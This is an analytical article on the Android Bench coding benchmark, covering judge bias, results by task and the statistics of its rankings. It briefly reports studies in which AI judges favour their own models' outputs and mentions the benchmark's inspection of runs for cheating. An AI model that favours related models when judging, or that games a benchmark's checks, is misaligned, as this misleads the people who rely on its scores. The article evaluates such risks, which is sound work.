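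Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, helps grade a test that includes other Google models. If it scores apps built by other Gemini models higher than equally good apps built by competitors' models, Google's entries have an unfair advantage.

Android Developers reports calibrating the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, over 360 runs. The judge gave identical scores each time it repeated a judgment, ignored irrelevant differences such as the time on the phone's clock, and marked down screens with missing parts. The identical scores suggest that randomness in the judge isn't what makes a model pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

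But a consistent judge can still be biased. A judge that added 0.05 to the score of every screen built by a Gemini model would have repeated its scores perfectly. To find such a bias, Google would have to compare the judge's scores with those of people or of another company's model, and it reports no such comparison on its methodology page.

Models that judge other models often favour their own work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that can read images. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, then scored the captions of all twelve, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores. All twelve models favoured their own captions, even after the researchers adjusted for some judges being generous to everyone and some models writing better captions.

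Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more biased judges. With reference captions, it scored its own work 2.64 standard deviations above the average from all twelve judges, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without references, the figures were 1.84 for Gemini and 1.08 for GPT-4o. The Android Bench judge also works from references, the condition in which Gemini's bias was stronger. But a standard deviation here measures how much the judges differed from one another, so if they mostly agreed, even 2.64 could be a small number of points.

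The models in that experiment were also judging text, where this bias may be strongest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of open models that compared pairs of answers. A family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges, and Google's Gemma models showed the largest effect. The effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how familiar the text was to each judge, measured by how predictable the judge found it. A screenshot contains much less of a model's own writing, especially when the app has to match a given design, so the judge has less to find familiar.

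More recent evidence on Gemini is reassuring. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) used three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to mark five models' answers to 522 questions about images and videos. Google's judge was Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is closely related to the Gemini judge in Android Bench. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. After adjusting for Gemini 3.6 Flash's tendency to give higher scores overall, its score for Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 0.38 percentage points higher than expected, too little to count as evidence of bias. However, the judges saw only written answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only Gemini model they marked.

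Two smaller comparisons used tasks closer to Android Bench. In *The Single-File Test* (2026), Gemini rated videos of web pages built by AI models, without knowing which model had built each page. It was more lenient than a human reviewer, but 17 comparisons were too few to establish whether it favoured its own pages. In *Dashboard2Code* (2026), a test in which models rebuild interactive dashboards, the visual scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 hardly changed when the researchers used GPT-5.1 as a second judge. It therefore seems unlikely that AI judges are strongly biased when they rate screens, but nobody has published a test of the judge that Android Bench uses.

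The inspection for cheating raises a separate concern because a model reads the code at that step. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared their answers with the real results. Most were too lenient towards their own programs, even though each question had a definite right answer. GPT-5, the most extreme case, was about twenty times as likely to wrongly approve its own failing code as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. The study did not include Gemini, and Google's two larger Gemma models showed no clear bias. If the model that inspects code for Android Bench has such a preference, it could miss cheating by related models more often than cheating by unrelated ones.

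Gemini 4 Argon placed sixth in October, so any bias in its favor wasn't large enough to put it first. On the nine Food Vibes tasks, where appearance probably counts most, Argon passed 8 of 45 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 22. Bias in the visual judge also has a limited effect on the pass rate, because a run that fails any other check fails regardless of its visual score.

But Argon might have done even worse with a different judge, so its place does not rule out a smaller bias. A small bias could matter in the middle of the table. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon finished one run ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so two wrongly approved runs would have been enough to put it ahead. Bias can affect the completion rate more easily, because a slightly generous visual score raises it even when the run fails. Google could largely settle the matter by having a Claude or GPT model score the same screenshots.

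### What a virtual phone can't show

A virtual phone simulates its camera, Bluetooth radio and graphics chip in software, so passing the camera task shows only that the feature works with a simulated camera. Android Developers acknowledges that the apps also connect to simulated servers on the same computer. The results therefore don't show how an app handles a slow or broken connection, a common problem for a food-delivery app on a real phone. Google plans to cover foldable phones, large screens and cars more widely in later versions.

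The scripted walk through the screens has a different weakness, which Google describes for the two app conversions. Because the script follows a fixed route, it can't reach the screens behind the first navigation button if that button is missing, and those screens lose marks even if the model built them well. This hardly affects the pass rate, because an app without its navigation button should fail anyway, but it can make the completion rate much too low.

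This may have lowered Sonnet 5.5's completion rate. In Google's October results, it averaged 0% and 21% on the two conversions, while Argon averaged 91% and 95%. Those two tasks lowered Sonnet 5.5's overall completion rate by about 5.5 points relative to Argon's. Without that loss, it would have had the highest completion rate in the table instead of the sixth-highest. A blocked script, a badly broken app or a penalty for reused files could each explain part of the gap. The only reason Google gives for all ten runs is "failed tests".

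## What the models passed and failed

The six leading models in the October table made 900 runs in total and passed 268. In Google's task-by-task results, all of those passes came from 19 of the 30 tasks. No model in the table passed any of the other 11, so those tasks did not affect the ranking.

### Passes by kind of task

This table breaks down each model's passes by kind of task. The last two columns show how many tasks each model passed at least once and how many it passed in all five runs.

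| Model | New features (25 runs) | App creation (50 runs) | Migrations (65 runs) | App conversions (10 runs) | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 17 | 24 | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 | 11 | 20 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
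| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The models did best at adding features to an existing app. They passed about half of those runs, compared with just over a quarter of the runs in app creation and in migrations. Android Developers also lists new features among the things AI does well. The six models' results were fairly close together on new features and furthest apart on app creation, where Sonnet 5.5 passed 23 runs and Fable 5.1 passed 7.

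The models did much worse on migrations that rebuild XML screens in Jetpack Compose than on other migrations. They passed 13 of 180 runs (7%) on the six Compose migrations and 95 of 210 (45%) on the other seven, most of which replace a library or a language.

The models passed 27% of their runs on Food Vibes, where they build Compose screens from scratch, so writing Compose screens is only part of the difficulty of migration. Android Developers also reports higher scores on new code. A migrated screen has to keep every behaviour of the old one, including undocumented behaviour.

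Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each passed fifteen tasks at least once, but Opus 5.5 passed eight of them every time and Sonnet 5.5 only four. Sonnet 5.5 ranked higher overall because it passed nine other tasks in four runs out of five. If Google ranked models by the number of tasks they pass every time, Opus 5.5 would be first and Sonnet 5.5 fourth.

Argon passed twelve tasks at least once, the same number as Fable 5.1 and one more than Astra. It passed only two of them every time, the fewest of the six models. Its low pass rate therefore comes less from how many tasks it can do than from how often it gets them completely right.

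### The fourteen tasks that separate the leaders

On fourteen tasks, the best and worst of the six models were at least four passes apart. A few of the names need explaining. Hilt and Koin are libraries that supply each part of an app with the objects it needs. Retrofit and Ktor are libraries for network requests. Kotlin Multiplatform lets an Android app share code with versions for other systems, such as the iPhone. Each number in the table is passes out of five:

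| Task | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droidcon: accessibility support | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Now in Android: video playback | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Now in Android: picture-in-picture | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Food Vibes: user account | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Food Vibes: bottom navigation and search | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
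| Food Vibes: All Filters screen | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Food Vibes: order tracking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food Vibes: promotions | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Book-search app | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bitwarden: Hilt to Koin | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Now in Android: Kotlin Multiplatform | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pocket Casts: Retrofit to Ktor | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Signal: Java to Kotlin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
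| Signal: profile-editing screens to Compose | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The other five tasks that at least one of these models passed hardly affect the order. Almost every run passed the Bitwarden two-pane settings task, and 25 of 30 passed the Now in Android camera task. Of the six models, only Opus 5.5 passed the BlueWallet conversion. Only GPT-6.1 Sol passed the task on Signal's phone-number screen, and only Argon passed the one on Signal's profile-creation screens, each in one run.

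No model was best at everything. Opus 5.5 passed every run of the Kotlin Multiplatform migration, and Sonnet 5.5 passed none. On Bitwarden's move to Koin, Sonnet 5.5 passed four runs and Opus 5.5 passed none. Astra was the only model to build the book-search app correctly every time.

The video playback results are the strangest. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra failed all ten of their runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, last in the October table, passed four of five. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had passed all five in September. A newer or higher-ranked model can be worse at a particular job, so a developer who needs a model for one kind of work may learn more from the results for that work than from the overall ranking.

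Sonnet 5.5 finished ahead of Opus 5.5 because of two Food Vibes tasks, bottom navigation and order tracking. It passed eight of its ten runs on those tasks, while the other five models together passed three of fifty. Sonnet 5.5 passed six more runs than Opus 5.5 on the two tasks, but only four more across the whole test.

### How Sonnet 5.5 beat Argon

Sonnet 5.5 passed 60 runs and Argon 32, a difference of 28. Four tasks account for 16 of those runs:

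- Sonnet 5.5 passed Signal's Java-to-Kotlin migration five times and Argon never did.
- On order tracking in Food Vibes, Sonnet 5.5 had four passes and Argon none.
- The score was also four to none on Signal's profile-editing screens.
- On bottom navigation in Food Vibes, it was four to one.

The user account, the All Filters screen and Bitwarden's move to Koin each added three runs. Argon did better than Sonnet 5.5 on only two tasks. It passed all five runs of the Pocket Casts migration, while Sonnet 5.5 passed three, and had its one pass on Signal's profile-creation screens.

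Argon came close on three of the four tasks in the list. Its average completion was 93% on order tracking, 93% on profile editing and 96% on bottom navigation, compared with 99% on all three for Sonnet 5.5. So most of Argon's failed runs on these tasks must have produced an app that largely worked, with some defect that Sonnet 5.5 usually avoided.

The Java-to-Kotlin migration task is to translate the part of Signal that loads images from Java into Kotlin. These are the two main languages for Android apps, and Java is the older one. Five of the six leading models passed every run, but Argon's code failed to build in four of its five runs and failed the tests in the other. Argon's average completion was 19%, and since a failed build scores zero, the one run that did build must have scored about 95%. If Argon had passed all five runs, it would have had 37 passes in total and finished fifth,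 ahead of Fable 5.1.

Android Developers gives this migration as an example of work that models do well, because the same rule applies in every file. But Google's four Gemini models in the table as of 11 November, including the new Gemini 4 Carbon, failed all twenty of their runs, twelve of which did not build. All thirteen models from other companies passed at least once.

This looks like a weakness that the Gemini models share, but all four also used the same coding agent, Antigravity SDK, which could be the cause. Google's results do not include the build errors, which would probably show whether the models or the agent caused the failure. In September, Claude Opus 5's code also failed to build in four of five runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna's failed in all five.

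### Completion gives another order

Opus 5.5 had the highest completion rate of the six models (85.6%), followed by GPT-6.1 Sol (82.8%), Fable 5.1 (82.4%), Astra (82.2%), Argon (81.8%) and Sonnet 5.5 (80.9%).

Sonnet 5.5 comes last mainly because of the two app conversions, where it averaged 21% on Habo and 0% on BlueWallet. Without those two tasks, Opus 5.5 averages about 87%, Sonnet 5.5 86%, GPT-6.1 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Astra 82% each, and Argon 81%. That order is much closer to the ranking by pass rate.

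On the 28 tasks that weren't conversions, the average failed run was about 75% complete for both Sonnet 5.5 and Argon. Sonnet 5.5 has the higher completion rate on those tasks because more of its runs passed, and each pass counts as 100%.

Models with the same average completion can also differ widely in how many runs they pass. On video playback, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra averaged 88%, as did Argon. Sol and Astra failed every run, while Argon passed three and averaged about 70% on the other two. A developer who can run the task several times and keep the best result would do better with Argon.

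A model can average 95% on a task without passing it once, because one small mistake in a run is enough to fail that run. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 both did this over five runs of Bitwarden's move to Navigation 3. In 39 of the 180 combinations of a leading model and a task, the model averaged at least 90% with no passes.

The reverse happened in November on a task involving Signal's screen for creating custom chat colours. Gemini 4 Carbon passed one of five runs but averaged 22%, because the other four runs scored close to zero. Fable 5.1 averaged 95% on the same task but never passed it.

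A model can have a low completion rate even when it has done most of the work. On Signal's phone-number screen, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Astra and Fable 5.1 all averaged exactly 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 29%, which is what one perfect run and four runs at about 11% would give. Most models seem to have either solved the task or stopped at the same low score. An early fault that kept the later checks from running would produce this pattern, but Google gives no reason beyond "failed tests". Argon averaged 58% but had no passes.

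The scores for replacing Hilt with Koin in Now in Android show a similar jump. Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Argon averaged 93%, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra averaged 47%. Fable 5.1's 56% fits one run at the higher score and four at the lower. A single fault apparently removed about half the marks. It could be obsolete code, for which the penalty halves a score, or a failed check with a large weight. In either case, a score of 47% does not mean that a model did half as much of the migration as one that scored 93%.

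### Opus 5.5 passed an app conversion

Opus 5.5 passed the full app conversion of BlueWallet in three of five runs in Google's table of 6 October, with an average completion of 99%, and in two of five runs in the 26 October table. Android Developers still makes two outdated claims, that no model has passed a full app conversion and that the best runs reach about 90% completion.

The 90% figure was already out of date on 17 September, when Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 99% on Habo, the habit tracker, in the first version 2.0 results. Each of those ten runs must have scored at least about 92%, but none passed, and Habo remains unsolved.

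The page may still be right that the missing piece is seldom the main part of the interface and is more often a dark theme, a secondary screen or information that disappears when the user turns the phone.

Sonnet 5.5's conversion results are hard to take at face value. It scored 21% and 0%, below the 25% and 3% of Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest-ranked model. Claude Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, averaged 80% and 59%. Opus 5.5's scores also fell between the two October tables, from 95% to 49% on Habo and from 99% to 79% on BlueWallet.

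Sonnet 5.5 seems unlikely to be so much worse than the older model at rebuilding an app, so a blocked test script or a penalty for reused files is the more likely explanation.

### Where runs stall

Google replayed recorded runs to find out why models with high completion rates pass so rarely. Android Developers reports that these models typically complete about 80% of a task early and then make very little progress. In one Habo run, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84% after 94 steps. It took another 121 steps and finished at 86%, without ever adding the statistics screen or the dark theme.

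Google's other examples are smaller faults in apps that look finished:

- **Lost input.** Astra rebuilt a Signal profile screen in Compose and scored 90%. Android normally destroys a screen and creates it again when the user turns the phone, so an app has to keep the user's input somewhere that survives this. Astra's version did not, and turning the phone erased whatever the user had typed.
- **Video that keeps playing.** Astra's video player for Now in Android scored 88%. When the user scrolled past the video, the app did not shut down the player, which went on playing in the background.
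- **Missing exit transitions.** Opus 5 changed more than 200 files to move Bitwarden to Navigation 3 and scored 95%. It left out the animations for leaving a screen, so the app stuttered visibly.
- **A widget that never updates.** Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each scored 86% on a home-screen widget for Now in Android. Their code read the latest news once, in the wrong place, and the widget did not change when new stories arrived. (This task is not among the thirty in the published results.)

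Android Developers describes what remains as work that "a senior engineer catches in code review". These four faults are easy to miss because the screen looks right until someone turns the phone, scrolls away or leaves the screen, or until new data arrives. The missing statistics screen in Habo is a different sort of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out even though it had the original app's code to compare with.

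The Bitwarden example doesn't quite match the published results. Android Developers describes a run in which all tests passed, but Google's September results list all five Opus 5 runs as failing tests. Perhaps the run passed Bitwarden's own tests but failed one that Google had added.

The examples also come from models that were in the September table, and Google has not published the recordings. They show how a nearly perfect run can fail, but not how often each kind of fault occurs. Not all failures were so close. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 29% on a WordPress screen, and the six leading models averaged between 47% and 86% on the Food Vibes map.

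Migrations from Hilt to Koin fail in another way. When the app is built, Hilt checks that every part will get the objects it needs. Koin usually looks for them only when the app is running, so a model can forget one and still produce an app that builds. The app then crashes when it reaches the part that needs the missing object. Android Developers reports that this happens often, and the October results are consistent with that. The six leading models failed 49 of their 60 runs on the two Koin migrations, and none of the 49 was a build failure.

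### The eleven tasks no October model passed

Four of the eleven tasks belong to Food Vibes, five are migrations, one is a new feature and one is a conversion. The middle column shows the lowest and highest average completion among the six leading October models. The last column shows which of the six models Google added in November passed each task.

| Task | Completion in October (%) | Passed in November |
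|---|---|---|
| Habo: Flutter to native Android | 21–99 | None |
| Food Vibes: sign-in by text message | 47–71 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, once |
| Food Vibes: design system | 42–79 | None |
| Food Vibes: map and location | 47–86 | GPT-6.1 Terra, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, once each |
| Food Vibes: restaurant list | 71–77 | None |
| Fossify File Manager: ViewModel layer | 94–95 | None |
| Fossify File Manager: main tabs and settings to Compose | 68–74 | None |
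| Bitwarden: Navigation 2 to Navigation 3 | 36–95 | None |
| Now in Android: Hilt to Koin | 47–93 | None |
| Signal: chat-colour screen to Compose | 62–95 | Gemini 4 Carbon, once |
| WordPress: invitation screen to Compose | 29–92 | None |

Even one pass proves that a task is possible and that its tests accept at least one solution. The November passes proved this for the maps, text-message sign-in and chat-colour screen tasks. They came from models in the middle of the table, and the DeepSeek model that solved the sign-in task ranked eleventh.

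There is no such proof for the other eight tasks. By 11 November, seventeen models had made 84 runs at each without a pass. Some may simply be hard, and others may have a test that rejects correct work.

The ViewModel task has the most suspicious results. Android Developers presents it as a success, saying that models apply a standard pattern consistently across 44 screens and 7,222 lines of code. The November entrants scored almost the same on it as the October leaders. Fourteen of the seventeen models, from seven companies, now average between 92% and 95%, and none has passed. They probably all fail the same check, and Google could say whether that check is fair.

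Navigation 3 seems to be a difficult task that models are getting better at. Android Developers gives an older completion rate of 40.9% and attributes the low rate to compile errors. Five of the six leading October models averaged more than 90%, and none of their runs failed to build. The sixth, Argon, was still below the older rate, at 36%.

The WordPress task also seems hard rather than faulty, because the models' scores on it vary widely. Opus 5.5 averaged 92%, up from 41% in the 6 October table, while Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 averaged 71% and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 29%.

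## How much of the ranking could be chance

Chance can easily produce gaps as small as some of those in the October table. Gemini 4 Argon finished two passes in 150 runs behind Claude Fable 5.1, the model one place above it, and four passes separated Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Claude Opus 5.5 at the top.

A model's score can vary by chance from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two coding agents and running each set-up ten times. The best and worst scores of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing was changed between runs. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words didn't reduce this variation. Two runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the small early differences grew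 into different solutions.

Android Bench has far fewer tasks, so each lucky or unlucky run changes the score more. Scores in that experiment typically varied by about 1.5 points, which corresponds to about six points on thirty tasks. Google runs each task five times, which reduces the variation to just under three points.

The choice of tasks also introduces luck. Google picked thirty tasks out of everything Android developers do, and a different thirty would have suited some models better and others worse. Running the models more times on the same tasks can't remove this kind of luck.

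### The ranges Google prints

Google prints a range beside each pass rate, such as 24.0 to 56.0% for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.0 to 33.3% for Argon. The note in Google's archive calls this the "expected performance range" and gives a p-value below 0.05, so it is presumably a 95% confidence interval. If the whole test were repeated 100 times, ranges calculated this way would contain a model's true pass rate about 95 times. Google doesn't explain the calculation in the archive or on its methodology pages, but the numbers are a good indication of the method it used.

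The simplest method would treat all 150 runs as independent, like 150 tosses of a coin. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of runs. For Sonnet 5.5 this is √(0.4 × 0.6/150), or 4.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 32% to 48%, which is half as wide as Google's range.

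The runs aren't independent, because five runs at the same task tend to end the same way. Sonnet 5.5 failed 15 of the 30 tasks in all five runs and passed 4 in all five, so on 19 tasks the last four runs repeated the result of the first. To account for this kind of dependence, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for tests of language models, advises averaging the repeated runs and treating each task as one observation.

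Sonnet 5.5's pass rates on the thirty tasks have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 43 points. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 7.8 points. Multiplying that by 2.05, the exact multiplier for thirty observations, gives a margin of 16 points and an interval from 24 to 56%, the same as Google's. The same calculation for Argon gives 9.1 to 33.6%, very close to the published 10.0 to 33.3%.

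The small mismatch for Argon suggests that Google used a computer simulation called a bootstrap instead of this formula. A bootstrap draws thirty tasks at random from the thirty, allowing repeats, and adds up the passes. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the totals. Every total is a whole number of passes, and so is each end of every range in the October table. Argon's range is 15 to 50 passes out of 150. Qwen3.8 Max had only 120 runs, and its range of 4.2 to 21.7% is 5 to 26 passes. Google has not published its method, so the conclusion that it resampled tasks is still an inference.

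Both methods assume that the thirty tasks are a random sample of a larger set of Android work. Google chose them by judgment, so the ranges account for chance differences between samples but not for any bias in the selection toward one kind of work.

### Comparing two models task by task

The ranges for Sonnet 5.5 and Argon overlap between 24.0 and 33.3%, but the overlap doesn't show that the two models might be equally good. For their true rates to be equal, chance would have to have raised Sonnet 5.5's score and lowered Argon's, both by a good deal, which is less likely than either error alone. If the two errors were independent, the margin for the difference would be √(16² + 12²), or 20 points, rather than the 28 points from adding the two margins.

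Even 20 points is too much, because both models did the same tasks. Much of each model's range comes from differences in task difficulty, which affect both models alike. Neither model passed the Habo conversion, for instance, so it lowers both pass rates without changing the gap. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and measures how much the differences vary.

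For Sonnet 5.5 and Argon, the task results work out like this:

1. Sonnet 5.5 had more passes on 12 tasks, Argon had more on 2, and they tied on 16.
2. The differences ranged from two passes in Argon's favour to five in Sonnet 5.5's. They add up to 28 passes in Sonnet 5.5's favour over 150 runs, or 18.7 points.
3. The standard deviation of the thirty differences is 1.66 passes out of five, or 33 points.
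4. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 6.1 points, and multiplying by 2.05 gives a margin of 12.4.

Sonnet 5.5's lead is therefore 18.7 ± 12.4 points, or roughly 6 to 31. This range does not include zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead. Pairing the results by task reduced the margin of error from 20 points to 12 because the two models mostly did poorly on the same tasks. The correlation between their task results is 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

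The next table gives the same calculation for other pairs, using Google's published counts. Google ran the models at unequal effort settings, and the figures don't adjust for that. The last column estimates how far the difference might move if Google ran the same thirty tasks again, based only on the variation among the five runs of each task.

| Comparison | Lead in runs | Lead in points | 95% margin for similar new tasks | 95% margin for the same tasks |
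|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 over Argon | 28 | 18.7 | ± 12.4 | ± 6.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Fable 5.1 | 26 | 17.3 | ± 10.7 | ± 6.1 |
| Opus 5.5 over Argon | 24 | 16.0 | ± 14.2 | ± 5.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 | 10.7 | ± 13.8 | ± 6.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol over Argon | 12 | 8.0 | ± 12.2 | ± 6.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 over Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2.7 | ± 12.2 | ± 5.8 |
| Fable 5.1 over Argon | 2 | 1.3 | ± 10.7 | ± 6.2 |

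The margin for new tasks is the relevant one for a developer with other Android work to do. Sonnet 5.5's leads over Argon and Fable 5.1 are larger than their margins for new tasks, and Opus 5.5's lead over Argon is barely larger. The other four leads in the table are smaller than their margins. GPT-6.1 Sol may well be better than Argon at Android work, but these results would also be unsurprising if the two were equally good.

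The order is more stable if the thirty tasks stay the same. The six models fall into three pairs: Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, then GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then Fable 5.1 and Argon. Another set of runs could easily reverse the order within any pair. If Google repeated all its runs with Fable 5.1 and Argon, Argon would come out ahead about two times in five. Every gap between models from different pairs is larger than its margin of error for the same tasks, except Astra's lead over Fable 5.1, which is 5.3 ± 5.4 points.

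### Small samples make the margins too narrow

The formula behind these margins relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works best with many tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated results with known true values, using 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Both the formula and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the problem was worse with fewer questions. Paired comparisons had the same weakness.

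Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that answered each question once, either correctly or incorrectly. Android Bench averages five runs, so the size of the error may differ, but the true margins are probably somewhat wider than those in the table. They recommend Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible pass rates and update it with the results. These gave accurate intervals even on small tests.

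A cruder check, which doesn't need the formula, counts only which model did better on each task, not by how much. Sonnet 5.5 beat Argon on 12 of the 14 tasks where they differed. If each model were equally likely to win any of those tasks, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the check supports Sonnet 5.5's lead.

Opus 5.5 beat Argon on ten tasks and lost on five. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. This check ignores the size of wins and losses, which puts Opus 5.5 at a disadvantage because its wins were much bigger than its losses. But its lead also depends heavily on Signal's Java-to-Kotlin migration, which Opus 5.5 passed five times and Argon never passed. Without that task, the lead is 13.1 ± 13.4 points, a range that no longer excludes zero.

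### Fifteen comparisons at once

Six models form fifteen pairs. When two models are equally good, the gap between their scores has a 5% chance of exceeding its 95% margin. If all six models were equally good, the fifteen comparisons would produce 0.75 false differences on average. A reader who looks through the table for gaps larger than their margins may therefore find one that is due to chance.

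In the October results, three of the fifteen leads (the first three in the table) are larger than their margins for new tasks. A fourth, Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1, is almost exactly equal to its margin, at 14.7 ± 14.7 points. Three or four is more than chance would usually produce, so the models are probably not all equal, but any one of the leads could still be due to chance.

The standard remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With fifteen, each margin grows by a little more than half:

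- Sonnet 5.5 over Fable 5.1 becomes 17.3 ± 16.7 points and is still clear of zero.
- Sonnet 5.5 over Argon becomes 18.7 ± 19.4, just short of clear.
- Opus 5.5 over Argon becomes 16.0 ± 22.2, well short.

Sonnet 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is smaller than its lead over Argon but more certain, because Sonnet 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by similar amounts on many tasks, while its results against Argon varied more from task to task.

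The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here, because the fifteen comparisons are all between the same six models. Someone who had decided before the results came out to compare only Sonnet 5.5 with Argon wouldn't need it. But most people became interested in that comparison because Sonnet 5.5 came first and Google's own model did badly. A model that comes first in a close field has probably had some good luck, so its true lead is likely to be a little smaller than the published one.

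Adding models to the table increases the expected number of false differences. The seventeen models listed on 11 November form 136 pairs, so about seven pairs would appear to differ by chance if all the models were equal.

### Tasks that share an app

The margins are also calculated as if the tasks were independent, but 19 of the 30 come from three apps: Food Vibes, Signal and Now in Android. Several failures in one app may have a single cause, so they are weaker evidence than failures in different apps.

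The size of this effect varies greatly between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from twelve code projects. For a typical AI system, the project a task came from explained only about 3% of the variation in results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 taken at random. The effect was much stronger in a mathematics test that used many versions of each question template. The typical error of a 100-question score on that test was 2.7 points when every question came from a different template and 9.2 points when the questions came from only ten templates.

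Miller gives a version of the standard error for tasks that come in groups. With the eleven apps as groups, the standard error of Sonnet 5.5's lead over Argon is 5.2 points, slightly less than the 6.1 points for separate tasks. So the results show no sign that shared apps make this lead less certain. But the method is unreliable with so few groups. In Qiu's experiment, a bootstrap that resampled whole projects was right 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two, instead of the intended 95%. Android Bench has eleven apps, but one of them supplies almost a third of the tasks.

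Leaving out one app at a time is a more direct way to see how much the ranking depends on it:

| Model | Passes on all 30 tasks | Without Food Vibes (21 tasks) | Without Signal (25 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60 | 38 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 39 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 | 31 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32 | 24 | 31 |

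Without Food Vibes, Opus 5.5 leads Sonnet 5.5 by one pass and GPT-6.1 Sol by three. Half of Sonnet 5.5's 28-run lead over Argon came from Food Vibes, and its lead on the remaining tasks is 13.3 ± 14.8 points. Without Signal, Argon moves above Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 take the top two places in all three columns, and Argon never ranks above fifth.

Developers who build new screens from design pictures have good reason to count the nine Food Vibes tasks, but those who maintain an old app may learn more from the other 21 tasks.

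### How many tasks would be enough

A gap of eight points, like the one between GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon, could matter to someone choosing a model. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a gap of a given size. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it is:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²**

Here d is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon, s is 0.33 and d is 0.08, so the formula gives about 130 tasks, more than four times as many as Android Bench has.

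About 65 tasks would bring the margin down to eight points. Even then, a real eight-point gap would show up as a clear difference only about half the time, because chance would make the measured gap smaller than eight points as often as larger.

The number of tasks needed to detect an eight-point gap between two models depends on how similar their results are. About 55 tasks would be enough for two models as similar as GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra, which pass mostly the same tasks. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Astra would take about 200, because they succeed on quite different tasks. These estimates are rough because they come from only thirty tasks, and they assume that new tasks would resemble the current ones.

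With thirty tasks, Android Bench has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two models if the gap is at least about 17 points. Among the top six models, only Sonnet 5.5's leads over Argon and Fable 5.1 are that large. Confirming a real gap of 2.7 points, the size of Sonnet 5.5's lead over Opus 5.5, would take about 1,200 tasks. Miller similarly suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, but that many is unrealistic when each task is meant to represent days of work.

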